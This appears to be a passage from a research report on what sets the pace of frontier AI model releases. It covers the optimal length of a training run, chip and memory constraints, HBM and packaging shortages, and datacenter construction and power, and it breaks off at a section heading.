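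Later work suggests that progress could be faster still. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to algorithms.

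The table below shows what this would mean for the best run. The sixfold row and the 6.7-month figure are new calculations from the published equations, not results from Epoch AI or Ho and colleagues. All rows use the original growth rate for chips, 0.281. The last column also assumes that budgets grow at the 2022 rate, a factor of about 2.8 a year, and that the developer adds chips during the run.

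| Algorithmic progress per year | Best run with the same chips and a fixed budget | Best run with chips added as budgets grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 14.6 months | 10.2 months |
| 3 times | 8.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 6 times | 5.8 months | 4.8 months |

Epoch AI left rising budgets out of its 2025 revision because it believes that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. That does not quite justify the omission. The last column shows that if the algorithms stay fixed during a run, growing budgets still shorten the best run by about two months at Epoch AI's own rate of algorithmic progress.

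The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no progress to 50 times a year, which would mean the best run lasts between 3.6 years and just under 3 months. Much of the spread comes from the Llama families. The first two imply progress of 4 to 5 times a year and the third implies 20 times, and the researchers trust the third least. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about 3 and 4 times. At those rates the best run lasts roughly 7 to 9 months.

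Sixfold may also be too high for this purpose, because Ho and colleagues measure the capability of finished models, so their estimate includes better post-training. A company gains nothing by delaying pretraining to wait for better post-training, since it can post-train an existing base model again. Only progress in pretraining should therefore count in the formula, which makes the best length for a pretraining run more than 5.8 months, though it is hard to tell by how much.

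A more basic problem is that the formula assumes algorithms improve with time. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains may instead come from using more compute, because some innovations save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. The paper estimates that two of these innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains it measured. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

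If this is right, a developer who waits a year and then trains at the same scale will gain less from better algorithms than the usual estimates suggest, so the optimal training run is longer than those estimates imply. A developer who expects a larger budget next year still has a reason to wait, because the larger run would benefit more from the same innovations.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this result does not give a new rate of algorithmic progress for the formula. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also considers an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happened, the best length for a training run could become considerably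 shorter.

### How long companies actually train

Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models of all kinds, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base model, have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. For large language models since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out, the factor is 1.4 a year. If that faster trend continued, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. They would reach a 5.8-month limit in early 2026.

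The largest runs with known lengths don't fit that trend well.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
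| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Training time rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then stopped rising. Grok 3 trained for 90 days, although it used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. xAI got the extra compute from more and faster chips. If training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, a run like GPT-4's would have taken about six months by the time of Grok 3. These are only a few models, and several of the numbers are estimates. But gw notes that outside estimates for the largest runs were still usually three to four months in late 2026.

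Falcon-180B trained for almost twice as long as GPT-4 but used less than a fifth of the compute. A developer can partly make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer, so frontier companies may not have the longest training runs in a given year.

Only two models in Epoch AI's data took longer than 8.6 months to train, OpenAI Five (296 days) and the game-playing system DreamerV3 (272 days). No language model on the list took longer than 180 days. This is consistent with the formula as an upper limit, but the support is weak because almost any theory that predicts runs shorter than nine months would fit the data too.

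### Why runs are shorter than the formula recommends

With a fixed set of chips, a three-month run would be the best choice only if algorithms improved about 40-fold a year. That is far above the central estimates, so the formula probably omits something that keeps runs short.

Developers do not seem to plan their runs around improving chips. In a sample of 95 training runs up to 2023, the average run used a chip that had come out about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. If developers were trading training time against better chips, shorter runs should also use more cost-effective chips than longer runs from the same year. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which the sample had four runs. Longer runs did get much more compute per dollar, which suggests that most developers could have saved money by training for longer and chose not to. One explanation,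 from people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, is that hardware and software progress are too hard to predict.

This is good evidence against the formula as a description of how developers make decisions, but weaker evidence against the upper limit. A company eager to release a model, or worried about losing customers to a rival, will train for less time than the formula's optimum, not more. Sevilla and colleagues argue that if many companies start runs at different times, the largest model in any quarter should come from a run close to the best length, even if nobody planned it. But that assumes the companies have similar budgets. A company with ten times as many chips can train for three months and still produce the largest model.

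Another problem is that the formula assigns the full cost of the chips to a single run, when a company can use them afterward to train the next model or serve customers. If a cluster lasts four years, a three-month run uses only about a sixteenth of its working life. This largely removes the main reason to stretch a run, which is to get as much work as possible out of chips already paid for.

A developer who rents chips by the hour can get the same compute from 1,000 chips in ten months or 10,000 chips in one month, at roughly the same cost. Since prices fall over time, the cheapest plan is to wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a very large number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept this, but did not study renting in depth because they were mainly interested in the largest models, whose developers cannot assume that so many chips will be available. The number of chips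 that can work efficiently on one model at once is also limited.

Technical failures and uncertainty also favor shorter training runs. Sevilla and colleagues mention Meta's OPT, a 2022 language model whose developers could not train it for more than one or two days at a time on a cluster of 128 machines because hardware kept failing. They also point out that committing a large sum to one long project is risky when nobody knows what chips and algorithms will look like in a year.

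### From run length to release interval

The formula limits the length of a single run, not the interval between runs. If a company trains one base model at a time and starts each run as soon as the last one ends, a limit of six to nine months on the run also applies to the interval. The company could release base models more often by overlapping its runs, and would release them less often if it used its cluster for other work between runs.

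Overlapping runs does not create extra compute, however. Suppose a company can spend 10²⁶ operations a month on pretraining and each new base model needs 3 × 10²⁶. If it trains one model at a time, it finishes one every three months. If it divides its chips equally between two runs, each takes six months, and with staggered starts it still finishes one every three months. To shorten the interval, it needs more chips or models that require less compute.

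Waiting for gradual progress also cannot explain long gaps between base models. Gottbrath and colleagues' reasoning implies that a run that would take three months with today's chips and methods finishes earliest if it starts today, as long as the best run length is greater than three months. An imminent new chip is an exception, because chips improve in steps. If the new chip gives twice as much compute for the same money, it would cut a four-month run to two months, so waiting for it finishes the run sooner only if it arrives within two months. A company might delay a run just before a chip launch, but it would have no reason to delay one for most of a year unless the model it wanted to train could not run on the older chips.

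Faster progress of any kind shortens the best length for a training run, but algorithms matter much more than chips. With threefold algorithmic progress, the best length is 8.7 months. It would rise to only 10.9 months if chips stopped becoming more cost-effective, but to more than three and a half years if algorithms stopped improving while chips continued to. This comparison covers only what a dollar buys, not chip shortages or the wait for a site with enough power.

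Pretraining used to fill only a small part of the interval. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a frontier run at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years, so shortening the run by a month would have done little to narrow the gap. That may have changed in 2026. If gw is right that five to six months separated OpenAI's last two base models, and each took three to four months to train, pretraining would fill at least half of the interval. Any further large reduction would then require shorter runs or enough chips for runs to overlap.

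Forethought also modeled what would happen if AI took over the research and made algorithms improve faster and faster. Its simplest version treats each generation as research followed by retraining, so doubling the pace of the whole cycle means halving the time for both. On its central assumptions, software efficiency has to double five times before research moves twice as fast. Halving the training time takes a sixth doubling, which the company has to use to train an equally good model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. Intervals would keep shrinking, but each halving would take about 20% longer than without retraining.

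The effect is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. In a second set of calculations, Forethought assumed that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about every month. Retraining then made the whole acceleration take about three times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Forethought describes this as rough work. The first set of calculations overstates the delay in one respect, because researchers can keep improving algorithms while a model trains. But it also assumes that the work can be split across chips well enough for a run with half the compute to finish in half the time. If it can't, retraining could slow the cycle much more.

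## What chip records show about accelerators, memory and interconnect

The formulas for the best length of a training run treat better chips as a gradual saving of money. They leave out the possibility that the model a company wants is too large to run acceptably on the chips it has, which could delay a new base model for a year or more. A simpler claim, that each generation of chips brings a generation of models, can be tested against records of which chips trained which models.

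### How long companies keep training on a chip

Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, used to release a new design about every two years. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, announced a "one-year rhythm" at Computex in 2024, and AMD announced a yearly schedule a few hours later, according to Constellation Research's *AI infrastructure is the new innovation hotbed with smartphone-like release cadence*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips came out in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. The latest major model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also arrived about a year apart, so chip launches look like a natural explanation for the interval between models.

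Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for the largest training runs. It matched 149 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, with the 14 chip designs used to train them. A design's "frontier lifespan" runs from its release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. Designs from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onward were used to train an average of 9.3 of these models each, and their median lifespan was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Earlier designs averaged 2.1 models each and had a median lifespan of 2.6 years.

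The 3.9-year median comes from five designs. Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since companies might still be using it. This may bias the median downward, because unusually long-lived designs are left out until companies stop training on them. Publication dates have a smaller upward effect, because a model usually comes out weeks or months after its training ends. The published counts also seem inconsistent. Dividing 149 models by 14 designs gives more than ten per design, which is higher than the average for either the old or the new chips. Epoch AI elsewhere mentions 88 frontier models, 64 of them with known chips, and the lifespans probably come from this smaller set.

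Even so, companies keep using an old design after a new one arrives. If each design stays in use for about four years and a new one arrives every two, companies train frontier models on about two designs at any time. With a new design every year, the same lifespan would mean about four. But the lifespans mostly reflect Nvidia's slower schedule, and yearly launches could shorten them.

So far there is little sign of that in the rental market. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Sales of Blackwell Ultra also kept growing as Rubin shipments began. These facts are better evidence of a general shortage than of what companies use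 for pretraining, because a customer may be renting old chips only to run finished models.

The 9.3 models per design came from all developers combined. That is about two large models per design for each of four or five companies, so the study doesn't rule out a looser link, where a company trains a couple of base models on one chip and then moves to the next.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

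A company can get more training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed for the ten largest models at any time since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | about 27% |

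Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year overall. Multiplying the three factors gives only about 3.6, because Epoch AI did not know all three values for every model. The share of time that chips spent on useful work also grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but this estimate covers only 22 models. The results changed little when Epoch AI considered the top five or top 15 models instead, though in the top five the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth.

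Faster chips were therefore the smallest of the three sources of compute growth. At these rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 19 months, whereas it would take almost seven years from faster chips alone. The largest runs with known lengths stopped getting longer after GPT-4, and without longer runs a tenfold increase takes about 32 months.

Grok 3 used 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly trained on Nvidia's A100 and Grok 3 on the H100, which is about three times as fast at the same numerical precision. The remaining factor of five or six must come mostly from xAI using more chips.

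New chip designs come out periodically, but the number of chips a company owns grows with every delivery. A company that wants a somewhat larger base model can usually add chips of the kind it already has instead of waiting for a new design. This weakens the case that chip launches set the schedule for model releases.

### Why memory could limit the size of a model

Some outside analysts make a stronger hardware argument, about memory rather than computing speed. They think the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one scale-up domain limits how large a model a company can serve to customers, and train by reinforcement learning, at an acceptable speed and price.

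To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Most large models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. But a server handles many users' requests together, and different requests need different experts, so it must hold all of them in memory and read most of them at each step. The server also stores a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text of every conversation. A common rule of thumb is to use half of the memory for the parameters and half for the cache. With much less cache, the server could handle fewer conversations at once, so each read of the parameters would produce fewer tokens.

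Chips within a scale-up domain exchange data fast enough to share this work on every layer, but connections between domains are slower. A company whose model is too large for one domain can put successive groups of layers on different servers, but each token then has to pass through all the servers in order. It can also spread each layer's experts across many servers, which requires a lot of traffic over the slow connections.

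Until recently, Nvidia's standard domain was a server with eight chips. The GB200 NVL72, the first of its Blackwell rack systems, joined 72. The table shows the effect on a model with 5 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes (TB) at 8-bit precision, or one byte each. The memory per chip comes from the manufacturer's specifications, and the last two columns use the half-and-half rule.

| System | Chips and memory per chip | Total HBM | Largest 8-bit model in one system | Systems needed for 5 trillion parameters |
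|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 × 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 0.32 trillion | 16 |
| H200 server | 8 × 141 GB | 1.1 TB | 0.56 trillion | 9 |
| B200 server | 8 × 192 GB | 1.5 TB | 0.77 trillion | 7 |
| GB200 rack | 72 × 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 6.9 trillion | 1 |
| GB300 rack | 72 × 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 10.4 trillion | 1 |
| Rubin rack | 72 × 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 10.4 trillion | 1 |

An H100 server takes 20 to 25 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so reading the half that holds parameters takes 10 to 12. With 16 servers in sequence, each token takes 160 to 190 milliseconds, which allows five or six tokens a second. A GB200 rack reads all of its memory, including parameters and cache, in about 24 milliseconds, which allows around 40 tokens a second. Both token rates are upper limits because they leave out computation and network delays. Developers can raise both rates by predicting several tokens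 ahead and checking the predictions together.

The difference matters even more for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write long answers before it can be trained on them. Suppose an answer takes 30,000 tokens and each training step waits for a complete set of answers. At 5.5 tokens a second, a step takes about an hour and a half, so three months of training allow roughly 1,400 steps. At 40 tokens a second, they allow about 10,000. In practice, companies can start new answers before the slowest ones finish, but a model that writes slowly still gets fewer training steps in the same time.

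On this view, companies could have pretrained larger models in 2024 but would have struggled to do anything useful with them. GPT-4.5 fits this view. It had a better base model but did not lead to a new line of products, and when it came out in February 2025, there were still few 72-chip racks to run it on.

The same analysts describe pretraining compute as growing in large steps about two years apart. By their estimates, GPT-4 used 20,000 to 25,000 A100 chips and about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022. The largest models trained in 2024 used about 100,000 H100s and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In 2026, a single site with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips would allow about 4 × 10²⁷. Each step multiplies compute by about 14 and the cost of the training system by about six. The 2026 figure is what such a site could supply, and models released that year may have been trained with much less compute.

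Each step relied on chips released about two years earlier. If that delay is the same for every design, it doesn't set the interval between steps. Designs launched two years apart produce steps two years apart, but yearly designs would produce yearly steps even with the same delay.

In newer estimates of the same kind, the steps look less distinct. The largest pretraining runs are estimated to grow two- to threefold each year between the models of 2024 and 2026, based on the assumption that developers could still have used H100s for all of them. That assumption fits better with the long chip lifespans Epoch AI reports. A company can pretrain a large model on old chips and wait for new racks only to run it.

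### How firm the memory limit is

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown that a model doesn't need to fit into one server. Its technical report describes running DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on groups of at least 320 chips in 40 servers. To limit traffic between servers, DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts on no more than four servers per layer. The model also uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and a frontier model that used many times more would have to send much more data between servers. Models too large for one server therefore seem possible but much more expensive to run.

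Lower precision also lets each server hold a larger model. At 4 bits per parameter, the 5-trillion-parameter model shrinks to 2.5 TB and needs eight H100 servers instead of 16, or four B200 servers instead of seven. A single B200 server could hold a 2-trillion-parameter model if its operator accepted a smaller cache. Unlike older Nvidia chips, Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 4-bit floating-point formats, so some of the advantage of new hardware comes from the chip rather than the rack.

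Google's record is harder to reconcile with the argument. Google linked its own accelerators, called TPUs, in groups of far more than eight chips for years before Nvidia sold 72-chip racks. If group size had been the main obstacle, Google could have moved to much larger models first. But at the end of 2024 it had gone more than a year without announcing a new large model. One possible explanation is that earlier TPUs had little memory per chip, and that TPUs connect mainly to their neighbors, so data may pass through several chips. The seventh generation, Ironwood, has about 49 TB of memory in a group of 256 chips, more than twice as much as a Rubin rack. Google began deploying it at large scale only around 2026.

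OpenAI never released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, even after racks became plentiful, which casts some doubt on the argument that a lack of racks stopped it from making one. Perhaps the company had a better base model by then.

The most serious weakness in the claim that hardware determines model size is that leading companies don't publish their models' parameter counts. Elon Musk has said that xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, which is about the range that 72-chip racks make practical. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders infer the sizes from prices, speeds and the hardware itself, so using those estimates to support the claim would be partly circular.

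### Memory and packaging supply in 2026

Suitable racks on the market help a company only if it can get enough of them. An accelerator needs logic chips to do the computing, stacks of HBM, and a way to join the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, joins them for most leading accelerators using a process called CoWoS, which places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

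Packaging limited accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the main constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Memory's share of accelerator component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. They could therefore get more logic chips quickly by outbidding makers of phones and computers, whereas more HBM required new factories. Logic chips may become harder to get, since Rubin uses a newer process with less spare capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced processes were already in short supply by September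 2026.

All three HBM manufacturers describe a long shortage. SK hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028 and expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026). It can deliver only half of the HBM that customers want, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which cites Reuters. Samsung has sold its entire HBM output for 2027 but predicts a tight market only through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron had committed over 75% of its planned production for fiscal 2027 by October, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. These companies benefit when customers and investors expect a shortage, so their signed contracts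 are stronger evidence than their forecasts.

New memory generations can make the shortage worse for a time. Samsung plans to begin mass production of HBM4E, the successor to the HBM4 in Rubin, in the first half of 2027. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that, according to Samsung, HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, use larger chips and need more steps to add metal wiring. Both changes reduce how much memory a factory can make.

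Packaging capacity has not caught up with demand either. TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Monthly capacity had grown from around 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average 180,000 a month in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rose steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it would average about 167,000, a little short of that demand.

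More complex chips also occupy factory equipment for longer. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin up to seven times as long. Suppliers of packaging equipment used to deliver in three to six months but now take up to eight.

Manufacturing time matters less for the interval. TSMC makes the logic for an accelerator about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and packages it about eight weeks before. But factories work on many batches at once, so the number of chips they finish each month matters more to customers.

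Buyers have responded by reserving supply years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. A company that has reserved chips can plan its next base model around their arrival, while others may have to choose between training a new model and serving existing customers.

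A persistent shortage can lengthen the interval between large steps in compute, though by how much depends on the size of the step. If the number of chips in the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 1.69, with chip speed improving as before and run length unchanged, a tenfold increase in compute would take about 46 months instead of 32. But a company need not wait for a tenfold increase. At the slower rate, it could train a model with three times the compute after less than two years.

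### Effects on size, price and dates

Rubin is a good test of whether model release dates follow chip launches, because both sets of dates are public. Nvidia sent the first samples to customers in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. It began selling complete racks in August, and by November they were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and other cloud providers, as Nvidia (2026) announced with its quarterly results.

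OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, too early to have pretrained, post-trained and tested it on Rubin racks, so it almost certainly pretrained the model on older chips. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were released in November. The fast fall in pretraining loss during 2026 therefore began before Rubin could have contributed to it.

The first deliveries were also too small to supply every leading company with a large Rubin cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* estimates from likely prices that $20 billion would buy between 2,550 and 3,975 racks. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips needs about 1,390 racks, which is between a third and just over half of the estimated total for that quarter.

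Blackwell is a more plausible influence on the 2026 models. Companies installed its 72-chip racks in large numbers through 2025 and 2026. In late 2025, supporters of the memory argument predicted that OpenAI would have enough racks to offer a much larger flagship to all its customers in mid to late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's September release fits that timing, although its size is not public and OpenAI's loss had started to fall quickly months earlier.

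Anthropic's base models also improved faster in 2026, which complicates the explanation because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, while OpenAI has depended mainly on Nvidia. If one company's chip launches set the schedule, the two developers should have sped up at different times. Amazon, Google and Nvidia may have made larger domains available at about the same time, since all three had systems with at least several terabytes of memory by late 2025. But research progress or competition could equally explain why both developers sped up together.

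Hardware's effect on price is easier to see than its effect on release dates. According to Observer, Kress said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May 2026, even though rents for Blackwell Ultra chips had risen by more than 60% since their introduction. Unless sellers gave up most of their margin, they must have been getting far more tokens from each hour of chip time. Newer racks can explain part of this increase, but smaller models and better software also raise output. Cheaper tokens can bring forward the general release of a large model that a company has already trained, because more customers can afford it.

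Faster racks could shorten the training run. Nvidia claims that 32,000 chips in GB200 racks train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100s, which would reduce a four-month run to one month. Nvidia chose this comparison. Developers can also use the extra speed to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, they seem to have mostly chosen larger models, since training times hardly changed.

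Installing hardware faster has a smaller effect. Large cloud companies had Rubin systems running about a month after receiving them, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. Models that depend on those racks can arrive about a month earlier, but the intervals between later models stay the same.

Memory per rack increases less often than new chips launch. A Rubin rack has no more HBM than the GB300 rack that preceded it, so it provides no extra room for a model that must fit in one rack. But Rubin reads its memory almost three times as fast, in about 13 milliseconds instead of 36, which makes it practical to pass each token through several racks. If reading memory may take at most 37.5 milliseconds per pass through the model, the half-and-half rule allows one GB300 rack or four Rubin racks in sequence. This raises the maximum model size at 4-bit precision from about 20 trillion parameters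 to about 80 trillion.

Nvidia's next big increase in memory per domain is planned for Kyber, a rack for the Rubin Ultra chip. It would hold roughly 110 TB, about five times as much as a Rubin rack, with most installations expected in 2028. If memory per rack is the binding constraint, developers that depend on Nvidia should make their next large jump in model size around then, while those with access to large TPU groups could make it earlier. If the Nvidia-dependent developers' base models keep growing every few months before then, something other than memory per rack must explain the timing.

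## What construction records show about datacenters and power

A company that has bought accelerators still needs a building to house them and enough power to run them. The largest AI datacenters use about as much electricity as a medium-sized city and take from one to several years to build, so waiting for them could plausibly delay new base models. Outsiders can check construction more easily than most other steps, because satellites photograph the sites and local governments publish many of the permits.

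### How outsiders date a building site

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI datacenters. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then follow each one over time. Free satellite images are coarse, but they are taken often enough to show roughly when land was cleared and roofs were built. Commercial images are sharp enough to show the fans on cooling units.

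Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's IT power, the power available to its computing equipment, by counting its cooling units and fans. They multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to get total facility power, which includes cooling. A site with one gigawatt (GW) of facility power has about 700 to 830 megawatts (MW) for computing. They can check the estimate against air-quality permits, which list the site's backup generators and gas turbines.

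Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. Without better evidence, it assumes a building began operating 150 days after its roof was finished, or later if power or cooling equipment was still missing. It expects 80% of its opening dates to be within six months of the true date, and 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These records are precise enough to measure build times in years, but not to determine whether a particular model waited a few weeks for a particular building.

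### Time to one gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that datacenters take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. That range relied on forecasts, including 2026 dates for five named sites. The table compares those dates with later estimates from Epoch AI's records of four of the sites (*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Prometheus*) and its page on the fifth, Fairwater Atlanta. The dates for reaching 1 GW are calculated from Epoch AI's IT power estimates and its usual allowance for cooling.

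| Site | Main AI users | Construction start | 1 GW expected | 1 GW reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | Mar 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI, Anthropic | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 | 1.3 years |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | Apr 2023 | Mar 2026 | Not on current estimates | |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Apr 2022 | May 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | About 5 years |
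| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | May 2024 | Jul 2026 | Nov 2026 | 2.4 years |

All five sites missed the forecast. New Carlisle missed by two months, which is well within the method's error, but five misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasts were too optimistic. The five-year figure for Prometheus is misleading because it counts from the first two buildings, and Meta began clearing land for a large group of later buildings only in June 2025.

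xAI's first Colossus datacenter in Memphis is the usual example of how fast construction can go. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, write that xAI built it from scratch in 122 days. Epoch AI dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 chips were running by September 2, or 131 days later, which roughly agrees. But xAI didn't start from scratch, as it converted a former Electrolux factory. The site also had only about 139 MW of IT power in September, around a fifth of what a 1 GW site has. The 122 days show how quickly a company can install chips in an existing building, which is a much smaller job than building a gigawatt site.

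Announcements of finished datacenters can be similarly misleading. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was fully operational ahead of schedule, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). A month later, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the site at 369 MW of IT power, so Microsoft was presumably referring to the first phase. The site is planned to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI had earlier expected the whole site to be running by September 2027.

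### How sites get their power

Datacenters usually get power by asking the local utility for a grid connection, but the wait has grown. In Northern Virginia it rose from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for a time. Some developers therefore build their own gas plants on or near the site. The efficient turbines that utilities prefer can also take up to seven years to arrive, so these developers have bought fuel cells, ship engines and turbines derived from jet engines.

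New Carlisle uses grid power, and there is little sign that its buildings had to wait for it. The first seven buildings had roofs about 11 months after land clearing began, and Epoch AI estimates that they were operating about five months later, in June 2025. Putting up the buildings was therefore the longest step. Epoch AI inferred the June date from the roofs, but Cleanview also reports that Amazon finished the first 500 MW that month.

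Power took longest at Prometheus. To save time, Meta put many of its chips in large weatherproof tents. It cleared land for one group of tents in June 2025 and had roofs on them by January 2026, but then had to wait until about the end of November for a gas plant, Socrates North, to power them. Another six tents looked finished in August 2026, but the plant that will supply them is not due until the third quarter of 2028. The first plant, Socrates South, seems to have been roughly on time. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* gives the plant's target as the third quarter of 2026, and drone video showed it running at about 69% of capacity on August 31.

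At Abilene, the delay seems to have come after the buildings and power plant were in place. The site had a head start because a 200 MW substation, built in 2022, could supply the first two buildings. Its developer, Crusoe, also got a permit for a 360 MW gas plant six days after applying. The first building was operating 16 months after land clearing began. The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026 and looked complete by then, as did the gas plant. But Oracle, which owns the chips, said in late April that only 200 MW was operating, and Cleanview reported that the two buildings were still offline in June. The fourth building's roof was in place in September 2025, so finishing and testing the inside took at least eight months, while Epoch AI normally assumes five.

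Outsiders can't tell how much of that time went into installing chips and how much into getting power and cooling to work. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that power and cooling problems took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Building a power plant was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of the datacenter and its gas plants, without chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a datacenter without chips.

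xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection by parking gas turbines on trailers just across the state border in Mississippi. State regulators there let such turbines run for up to a year without the usual permit. By mid-May 2026 the Colossus 2 site had about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW and no power from a utility, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April, arguing that the turbines did need permits, and later asked a court to shut them down. xAI replied that its datacenters "cannot currently function" without them. This approach saved perhaps years of waiting, but a court could take the power away again.

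### Lead times and the growth of compute

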